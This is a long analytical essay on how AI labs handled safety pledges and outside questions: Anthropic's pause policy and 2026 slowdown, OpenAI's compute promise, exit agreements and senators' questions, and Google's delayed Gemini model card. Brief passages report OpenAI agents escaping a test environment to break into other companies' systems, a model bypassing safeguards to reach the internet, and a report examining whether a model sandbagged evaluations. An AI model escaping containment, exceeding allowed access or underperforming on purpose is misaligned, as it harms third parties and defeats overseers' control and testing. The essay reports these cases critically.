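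Anthropic gave its reasons openly. It wrote in the new policy, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer, that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and more careful companies could no longer do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that with AI advancing so quickly, unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company preferred to respond flexibly rather than tie itself "to the mast".

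This is a serious argument against stopping alone, but it applied equally in September 2023, when Anthropic also had competitors and made the promise anyway. The board member's image of Odysseus is also an odd choice, because Odysseus had his crew tie him up precisely because he expected to want to be let go later.

Two people at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry, criticised the change, according to the institute. Sarah Myers West described the old pledge as a promise to stop building if Anthropic's tools outran its ability to control them. Heidy Khlaaf said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, and complained that the policy had always focused on future catastrophes at the expense of present harms such as chatbots' errors. Neither answers the point about competitors in these remarks. But West does identify what was lost,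 because publishing more about risks does not replace a promise to act on them.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### The hunger strikes and Hassabis's answer

In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop racing to build more powerful AI. Trazzi wanted Google DeepMind to say publicly that it would halt if the other leading labs agreed to halt too. Neither company did what the strikers asked.

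Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, came closer to an answer in January 2026. An interviewer at Davos asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it, and he said he thought so. Semafor reports that at about the same time, he and Amodei both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Hassabis's remark resembles the sentence Trazzi wanted, but he made it in an interview, without saying what the company would do if a rival refused, and Google DeepMind has not written it into its rules.

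### Support for a joint slowdown in the summer of 2026

On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight (recursive self-improvement). The call was consistent with what Anthropic had done in February. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company as saying that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else.

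The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that this was not "a genuine call to slow down" and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The magazine asked Anthropic how such a brake would work but got no reply.

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter from employees of the labs, appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nearly half of the signatories worked at Anthropic, and 267 withheld their names. They said that every company and country was under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI helps to build AI.

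The letter asks for less than its reception suggested. Mowshowitz supports it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* but notes that it asks people to prepare for later coordination, not to change pace now. Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the regulatory climate might explain this. The US government had recently made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks under export controls and made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its own.

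The employees addressed their petition to the government and asked their employers for nothing, so they did not use their leverage over the labs. Several of the employers supported them. Amodei and OpenAI's Pachocki signed, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. A company that helps draft a petition can make sure that endorsing it won't require anything the company had not already planned.

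Individual researchers were more forthright. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared what was coming to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said people had to coordinate to survive it. On 6 September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He said he expected and hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" until the industry had shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

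### Amodei's September essay

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the same week. He had also worked at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Fortune (2026), he thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as careful.

A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, posted their agreement the same day. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest labs took nine hours to back a slower pace.

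The essay is precise about which promises Anthropic was making alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps:

1. Each leading lab gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast unchecked progress may go.
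3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which lets outsiders verify a slowdown. The slowdown itself comes in the second step, which depends on the other companies, and Amodei says some forms of it would be legally difficult without government support. He adds that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

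More than three years after the April request, Amodei also said that the 2023 pause "made little sense" because nobody could have used the extra time well. He said models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and studying their alignment would have been like doing human psychology on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two would be very valuable now, because researchers can learn so much from current models about what can go wrong.

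Karnofsky had taken the opposite view at the time. In *We're Not Ready* he said that the models of 2023 could already teach researchers a huge amount, and that better information security, which he thought could take years to build, was needed in any case. The best argument against pausing early was the question "what would you do with the time?" On alignment Amodei may be right, since researchers in 2023 could not have studied a swarm of agents that did not exist. The argument is weaker for security. In November 2026 Anthropic said it was delaying its next model partly because it needed time to protect the weights.

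### Pauses that companies actually made

OpenAI paused some of its work at least twice in 2026, though it had published no threshold requiring it to. In July it revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios, Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training. Axios also reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results.

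In the second, broader stoppage, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). An internal model had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. When OpenAI resumed, it trained its frontier models with no live internet access, and it now has a central system that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Few of the requests since 2023 had led to changes in practice like these. But OpenAI decided for itself when the problem was serious enough to stop and when it was safe to resume.

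Anthropic's turn came on 30 November. Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next generation of models, the first and largest stage of training, from November until at least January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists what else it had done:

- It held back general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse, which delayed some launches.
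- It moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.
- It adopted a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, before using that model for research on improving future ones.

Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic accepted this real disadvantage alone, although it had argued in February against unilateral commitments. It has not said which results in January would satisfy it, so the delay remains a decision rather than a commitment.

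The 14-day wait is closer to a rule, although Amodei calls it an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports him saying that it might grow longer. Only the embedded evaluators would be able to check whether Anthropic keeps to it.

### What the November essay promises

The announcement came in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which is mostly about law. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, to limit the speed at which AI improves AI, and to pace the frontier as a whole. The limit he has in mind is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He is asking the law to impose a far longer delay on everyone than the 14 days Anthropic has accepted on its own.

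He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes people can build AI safely. He adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a promise to stop alone, and it is far weaker than the one Anthropic made in 2023. It applies only if the company's leaders change their minds. It is also hard to see what would change them, because any accident can be blamed on how that system was built rather than taken as evidence that nobody could build it well.

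Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly criticizes Amodei for asserting, more than arguing, that good operations and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. In Mowshowitz's view, only this claim justifies Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front so that other labs copy its safety practices. If those practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks, the strategy speeds up the race for too little benefit. He nevertheless agrees with Amodei that federal law should leave states free to go further, and that obeying it should not protect companies from being sued.

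*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception elsewhere. In an essay published the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become, as Lotz reports. Both companies thus support rules that bind all AI companies. But Pachocki's promise to withhold scaling "as needed", Amodei's sentence in brackets and the delay clause in Anthropic's policy all leave the decision to stop alone to the company's judgement. None of them states the verifiable observations for which the October 2023 post left a blank.

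### The statement against Anthropic

A group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement* twelve days before the second essay, just before Anthropic's share offering. It accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the centre, a research and advocacy non-profit, as one member of the coalition, though the centre's newsletter says it led the effort.

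The signatories, who agree on little else, range from Soares of MIRI to Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, also picks out Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into. Such a broad group could agree that Anthropic's conduct does not match its image, but probably not on what Anthropic should do. The statement contains no questions for the company or conditions for it to meet.

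Its charge that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges" is only partly right. The company did weaken its pledge to pause, but it published the new policy and an executive defended it in *Time*. The signatories sought leverage by choosing the moment when Anthropic most needed its reputation, but the record offering went ahead the next day.

### What moved the companies

Incidents explain OpenAI's pauses better than requests do. Each pause followed a breach, and Altman named the Hugging Face breach as the reason for the first. People had been asking labs to pause since March 2023, including through hunger strikes outside two lab offices, but those requests had not produced a comparable result.

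Anthropic's case is less clear. In September Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face breach showed what a swarm of agents might do. He did not cite any request. Yet rapid progress cannot be the whole explanation, since Kaplan had cited it in February as a reason to drop the promise to pause. The new developments by September were the breach, Anthropic's own less severe incidents, and stronger evidence that AI was speeding up AI research.

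Employees may have had some influence. Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from their letter and linked to it, and The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* notes that his call came only days after Coxon left. But he had signed the letter, so the phrase could reflect what he already thought. The evidence is weaker that the November statement led to the delay Anthropic announced twelve days later. The company had been moving staff to safety work for months, and it would have had to make a decision about a training run planned for November at about the time the statement appeared, or earlier.

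## The US senators' twelve questions to OpenAI, 2024

In July 2024 five US senators sent OpenAI twelve questions, mostly about its existing promises and practices. These should have been easier to answer than the requests to pause, which were about what a lab would do in future. Some of the questions were about contracts that stopped former staff from criticising the company and computing power that OpenAI had promised to safety research, both of which had been in the news since May. OpenAI replied nine days later.

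### The compute promise

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years. Compute means computing power, for a lab mostly time on specialised chips.

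The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never got close to 20%. OpenAI gave it far less in the quarterly budgets, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Five of the six said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired Altman and then had to take him back. The sixth said the team had been short from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

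### The exit agreements

A few days before that article, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI made departing employees sign an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed was a violation. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, stood to lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, quotes the Vox report.

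The agreements also made the compute promise harder to check. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or equity, so the public learned about the shortage mostly from people it could not identify.

Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and said of the threat to do so, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Four days later Vox published internal documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. One document, dated 10 April 2023, set up the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity and gave it sweeping powers. Altman had signed it, according to Business Insider, and Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that other senior executives had signed such documents too. Altman may not have read every clause, but his signature shows that he had been given the terms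 a year before he said he was unaware of them.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that Altman and two other executives took questions about the agreements at the company's weekly staff meeting on the day the documents appeared. The next day, 23 May, OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the ban on criticism. The ban still applied to people whose agreements were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. The company removed the ban from its standard exit papers too. NBC Los Angeles quotes a spokesperson saying that OpenAI was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

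### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former employees of AI labs, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter on 4 June. All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Twelve days earlier, the company had promised not to punish former staff for criticising it.

Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that employees are among the few people who can hold the labs to account while governments do not oversee them effectively. Ordinary whistleblower protection would not help much, they said, because it focuses on illegal acts and many of the risks of AI are not yet regulated (a later section covers the laws passed since). They asked the labs to commit to four principles:

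1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let staff raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

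OpenAI had already granted most of the first request. The other three concern confidentiality as well as criticism, and the May release had not covered confidentiality. OpenAI told Axios (*OpenAI insiders' call*) that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee. A hotline meets part of the second request, but the committee does not meet the rest because OpenAI's own board members and safety leaders ran it.

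### The senators' letter and OpenAI's reply

In July, whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, that the company's agreements broke federal law. *The Washington Post* reported the complaint on 13 July. A day earlier, it had reported that OpenAI rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a launch date in May.

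The U.S. Senate (2024) letter of 22 July cites these articles, along with Vox's and Kahn's, as the reason for writing. Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King signed it and asked Altman to answer by 13 August. They did not threaten a subpoena or any other penalty, so their leverage was publicity and the chance that Congress would legislate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July, almost two weeks early.

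Two other members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), quoted Kwon's reply at length in their own letter, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* reported other parts. The table compares the reply with the senators' main questions.

| Senators' question | OpenAI's reply | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Will OpenAI honour its promise of 20% of its computing resources for AI safety, and by what steps? | It upholds a commitment of at least 20% of the resources it "had secured", over several years | Partial: a yes to a smaller promise, without the steps |
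| 2. Will it confirm that it won't enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements? | It has voided them for current and former staff, except where they are mutual | Direct, with an exception |
| 3. Will it drop other ways to penalise critics, such as keeping them out of share sales? | It has never cancelled vested equity and will not | Substitute |
| 4 and 6. How can staff raise concerns, and what protects them from retaliation? | They can use an anonymous "Integrity Line", introduced in March 2024, and the staff handbook forbids retaliation | Direct |
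| 9. Will it commit to letting US agencies test its next foundation model before release? | It is "moving towards an agreement" on early access | Partial: an intention, without a commitment |

The remaining questions covered topics including protection against model theft, outside experts, monitoring after release, and OpenAI's plans for keeping its White House commitments. The senators also asked whether employees had raised concerns about the company's cybersecurity. One critic of the reply listed this among the important questions OpenAI had ignored.

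The third answer most clearly addresses a different question from the one asked. OpenAI is a private company, so its staff can usually turn their equity into cash only when the company arranges a sale, called a tender offer. One in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $86 billion. A former employee excluded from these sales still owns the equity but cannot sell it. The senators asked specifically about tender offers, but Kwon replied about cancellation of equity, which OpenAI had already ruled out in May. The same critic found this puzzling, since OpenAI had little to gain from excluding people and could easily have promised not to. Leaving the point open gave former staff a reason to stay quiet.

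On government testing, Altman posted the next day that OpenAI and the US AI Safety Institute were still negotiating terms for "early access to our next foundation model". The Decoder reported that OpenAI "is providing" the access, although the agreement was not yet final. Warren and Trahan asked whether the institute would have the authority to delay or stop a release, which neither Altman nor Kwon had mentioned.

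### Twenty per cent of what?

The senators misstated the promise by asking about 20% of OpenAI's "computing resources". OpenAI had promised 20% of what it had secured by July 2023, and the difference between the two amounts grows as the company acquires more computing power. It was also unclear how the 20% would be spread over the four years. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the Superalignment team, and could imagine 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of it left to the end.

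Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year in July 2023, and that its total grows to 1,000 units a year by the fourth year of the promise.

| Reading of the promise (illustrative numbers) | Units for safety in year four | Share of that year's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of current compute, as in the senators' question | 200 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 amount, every year | 20 | 2% |
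| 20% of the 2023 amount in all, with 1% in each of the first three years and 17% in the fourth | 17 | 1.7% |
| 20% of the 2023 amount in all, at 5% a year | 5 | 0.5% |

On the last reading, OpenAI could keep its promise and still give safety one fortieth of the compute the senators asked about. Nobody outside the company knows how fast its compute has grown, but the growth has been large. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May 2026 that the company would spend about $50 billion on computing that year, compared with roughly $30 million in 2017. A fifth of the 2026 figure would be about $10 billion.

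Kwon's wording, "had secured", was accurate, but a reader who did not already know about the limit would probably have missed it. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate 20% of "its computing resources", and The Decoder described Altman's post in the same words. Both outlets thus credited OpenAI with a larger promise than the one it confirmed in its letter to the senators.

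Kwon also wrote that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", and not to one team. If so, the Superalignment team's shortage of compute was not in itself a breach. The critic of the reply at first called this gaslighting, because the announcement had introduced the team and the compute in the same sentence. The critic posted a correction after finding a passage further down the announcement, where OpenAI dedicates the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and says it expects many teams to contribute.

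Kwon was right that OpenAI had not promised all of the compute to one team. His account of what the compute was for was less convincing. The 2023 announcement described the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. Kwon's phrase, "AI safety", covers both, which would let the company count work it was going to do anyway toward the promise. The critic still thought OpenAI had violated the spirit of the promise, since it had called the team its "chief basic research bet" and then refused the team chips without saying when it would get them.

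An outsider checking either version of the promise would need to know how much compute OpenAI had (in July 2023 for the promise itself, today for the senators' version), how much of it went to safety, and what the company counts as safety. OpenAI holds those records. Brockman's figure helps very little because it covers spending in a different year and does not separate out safety. The promise runs until July 2027, and until then OpenAI can say that most of the compute is still to come.

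Another 20% figure appeared in September 2026, when The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI had expanded its monitoring of its models' written reasoning. OpenAI said the monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, which is the compute used to run those models. It did not say how much of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders cannot use the figure to assess the 2023 promise. OpenAI could plausibly count this monitoring as "AI safety" in Kwon's sense, but whether it is also research into aligning superintelligence is debatable.

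### Follow-up letters

Senator Charles Grassley was questioning OpenAI separately. On 19 and 29 July, his staff asked the company for records. On 1 August, the day after Kwon's reply, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman with three questions and a deadline of 15 August. He asked for copies of the revised agreements, the number of SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023, and how often employees had asked for permission to give information to federal authorities, with the outcome each time. He asked the last question because whistleblowers had alleged in their complaint that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to the government.

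On 8 August, Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI how many reports the Integrity Line had received and how many had reached the board. They requested copies of the messages OpenAI had sent to staff in May and July, and asked which document governs if the handbook and an employee's contract conflict. Kwon had told the senators that the handbook lets employees report to any government agency, but that would do little to reassure an employee whose contract forbids such reports and overrides the handbook.

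It is harder to give a substitute answer to these requests than to the first twelve, because anyone can see whether a company has supplied a number or a document. But Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, told *The Washington Post* that the senators' requests were "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect of the agreements, according to Whistleblower Network News.

### Why the contracts changed and the compute question stayed open

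OpenAI had released its former employees two months before the senators wrote, so the senators did not cause the release. They obtained a written confirmation, which other members of Congress could then quote to the company. OpenAI sent staff a further message and updated its documents in July. That could have been a response to the complaint to the SEC, the *Post*'s articles, Grassley's staff or the five senators, and the dates don't show which.

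OpenAI made the change in May mostly because evidence forced it to. Once Vox had published the documents, OpenAI could no longer deny what they contained, and Altman could dispute only what he had known. Former employees could also check the remedy. Everyone covered by the release received a message that they could compare with their own contract and show to a reporter. Some evidently shared it, since both CNBC and Bloomberg saw it within hours.

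Nobody held an equivalent document about compute. Members of the Superalignment team knew how much they had requested and received, but probably not how much the whole company had secured in July 2023. After May 2024 the team no longer existed, so no single group could say whether the chips had arrived.

The two concessions also differed in how much they required of OpenAI. In May it gave up the threat to cancel people's equity, which it said it had never done. Keeping the threat would have angered the staff it depended on and, if the whistleblowers were right about the law, exposed it to penalties. Setting aside compute for long-term research, however, leaves less for training models and serving customers.

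### The two promises since 2024

Former employees have criticised OpenAI openly since the release. In September 2024 Saunders (2024), who had signed the "Right to Warn" letter, told the Senate that he resigned because he had "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. In April 2025 twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of, and was involved in, the company's practices. Markov worked by then for Anthropic, a competitor.

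One would expect this if OpenAI were keeping its word about criticism, although such evidence would not include people with mutual agreements. The release does not protect current employees from dismissal. That issue returned in 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers in circumstances that they and the company dispute.

The situation on compute has changed little since July 2024. OpenAI says it is keeping its promise, but outsiders cannot measure whether it is, and the people who worked on the problem say OpenAI did not keep the promise while they were there.

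Schatz, Katie Britt, James Lankford and Chris Coons later wrote to OpenAI and seven other companies, asking for answers by 8 January 2026. *Schatz, Britt, Colleagues Press AI Companies*, from Schatz's office, shows that the senators now wanted the companies to commit to regular public reports with each model release, partly because chatbots had encouraged children to harm themselves. They complained that companies sometimes launched products without such reports and decided for themselves which releases were major enough to need one.

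Members of Congress were still getting partial replies from OpenAI in 2026. In August, Casar (2026), a congressman from Texas, asked the company about the cyberattack by its agents on Hugging Face. OpenAI answered three weeks later, partly by referring to its own blog post and to reports by outside investigators. Casar wrote back listing nine points it had left unanswered, starting with how many times its models had reached the internet without authorisation during training or testing. OpenAI had acknowledged earlier activity in May and June in a footnote, but had not said how many cases there were.

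## The complaint about Google's missing Gemini 2.5 Pro safety report, 2025

Anyone can see whether a company has published a model card, whereas outsiders could not measure OpenAI's compute. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, let anyone use it for free, and said that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google published nothing about how it had tested the model for safety. Over the next five months reporters, campaigners and members of the British Parliament asked it for that information.

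### From release to report

On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming". A day later Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that Google had not published a card because it considered the release "experimental". The campaign group PauseAI quotes this explanation in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. It implied that Google did not owe a report yet, although the spokesperson had implied that Google owed one and would deliver it late.

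Fortune also asked whether the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart had tested the model. The spokesperson did not answer, although Google had given the British institute earlier versions of Gemini. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported this in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* on 9 April, when Google had still not published a model card.

The model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Google relabelled the model a "preview" the same day, although PauseAI says it was essentially the same model as before. The six-page card did not mention outside testers. Nolan recalled in August that one expert on AI governance had called it "meager" and "worrisome". On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers", without naming any. It published a longer report in late June, about three months after the release. According to PauseAI,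 Google had not named the testers, or said whether a government was among them, in any document it had published up to then.

Google also cut back what it promised to publish. The introduction to the April version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promises a detailed technical report once per model family, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". By 9 May Google had removed the promise of separate reports from the introduction. Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, warned that if Google reported only once per family, it might publish no results for versions it had trained further for work such as coding or cybersecurity. Fortune reported that he also pointed out that such versions can behave very differently from the model they come from.

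A model that keeps the "experimental" label can go without a model card permanently, even if the public has used it. In the autumn of 2026, Google DeepMind's list of its cards, *Model cards*, had no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a footnote, Google had released it "as an experimental model only".

### What Google had promised

PauseAI accused Google of breaking two of the Seoul commitments. Paragraph I requires a company to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". PauseAI said Google had violated the spirit of this by publishing its first safety report almost a month after releasing the model.

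"Spirit" was the right word, because paragraph I requires a company to assess risks but not to publish anything. A late report is therefore poor evidence of a breach. Google said it had done its tests before the release, and PauseAI offered no evidence that it hadn't. The words "as appropriate" also let a company decide that it needs no outside evaluation.

The charge under paragraph VIII, which PauseAI called an explicit violation, is stronger. Google could have met its duty to explain outsiders' role by saying that no government had tested the model, but it would not say yes or no even when reporters asked directly. Google could argue that a general account of its work with governments is enough, because the paragraph sets no deadline and does not clearly require a new explanation for each model. That argument would be weak, given its refusal to answer the reporters' question.

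Google did not tell Fortune that it was relying on paragraph VII's exception for dangerous or commercially sensitive information. That exception would have been hard to invoke, since merely disclosing that a government institute had tested a model is unlikely to help a rival or a terrorist.

In July 2023, Google committed to the White House that it would report publicly on each significant new model. That commitment applies to the missing model card more directly than anything in the Seoul text. It is ambiguous about which frontier counts as "current", but this doesn't matter here because Google itself said that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat its competitors in March 2025. Nolan and Kahn concluded that the commitment almost certainly covered the model.

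PauseAI nevertheless based its complaint on the Seoul commitments, saying that it wanted to protect the legitimacy of the international AI summits and make future regulation easier to pass. The choice also suited a British audience, since the British government had co-hosted the Seoul summit, while the White House commitments were made to an American administration that had since left office. But neither text says how soon after a release the report is due, so Google could say that the report was still coming.

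### The protest and the letter

PauseAI called a protest in London for 30 June and expected more than 100 people, which would have made it the group's biggest demonstration so far. On 29 August, PauseAI published an open letter, signed by 60 British parliamentarians, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Lord Browne of Ladyton, a signatory, warned of a dangerous race to deploy powerful AI if companies like Google treated their commitments as optional.

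The parliamentarians wanted Google to do three things:

1. define deployment as the point when the public can use a model;
2. commit to a set timetable for publishing safety evaluations of all future models;
3. name the government agencies and independent testers involved in each release, and say exactly when they did their tests.

These requests are unusually good because each would fix a problem the episode exposed. If "deployment" meant public access, Google could not delay a report by calling a publicly available model experimental. A timetable would set the deadline that the Seoul commitments lack. If outsiders knew who had tested a model, they could ask the testers whether the company's account was right.

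The signatories had little power to obtain any of this beyond press coverage and the possibility that Parliament would one day legislate.

Google replied to Fortune the same day. A spokesperson said that the company stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson added that Google's models undergo safety checks, "including by U.K. AISI [the AI Security Institute] and other third-party testers", and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception".

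This at least partly answered Fortune's question from April, but the statement doesn't include the date when the institute received the model. The phrase "as part of our development process" suggests that it was before the release, but the sentence would also be true if the institute had started testing after 25 March or had tested a later model in the 2.5 family. The date matters because tests that begin after a release can help a company fix a model, but can't help it decide whether to release the model, which is the purpose of paragraph I.

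In their three requests, the parliamentarians asked what Google would do with future models. Google instead replied in its statement that it was already keeping its promises.

### What Google published with later models

Google has been quicker with its flagship models since then.

| Model | First access for outside users | First safety document | Gap | Fuller report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, the public | Six-page card, 16 April 2025 | 22 days | Late June 2025 |
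| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025, the public | Card, 18 November 2025 | None | Separate frontier safety report, November 2025 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026, the public | Card, 19 February 2026 | None | None listed by July 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, selected cybersecurity partners | Card and report, 13 October 2026 | 13 days | Over 90 pages, 13 October 2026 |

Google's safety reporting improved between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says it contains more essential information than earlier cards. Google also separately published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which applies the company's safety framework to the model. The framework covers four areas where Google thinks severe harm is most likely: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; the automation of AI research;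 and harmful manipulation. It also takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. Someone who saved an early copy of the model card says that Google put it online some hours before the launch and then took it down. If so, Google had finished the card before it released the model.

Google's safety reporting for Gemini 3.1 Pro was less detailed than for Gemini 3 Pro, though no slower. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the model as Google's most advanced for complex tasks. Yet in July 2026 Google DeepMind still listed a full safety report only for the less advanced Gemini 3 Pro. This is consistent with Google still writing one full report per model family.

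Google published even more detail for Gemini 4, far more than the six pages of April 2025 could have held. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has chapters on misuse, on how well the model's safeguards resist attack, and on loss of control. It considers whether the model might notice that it is being tested and deliberately do badly. It also finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning that the model does not greatly speed up AI research as a whole.

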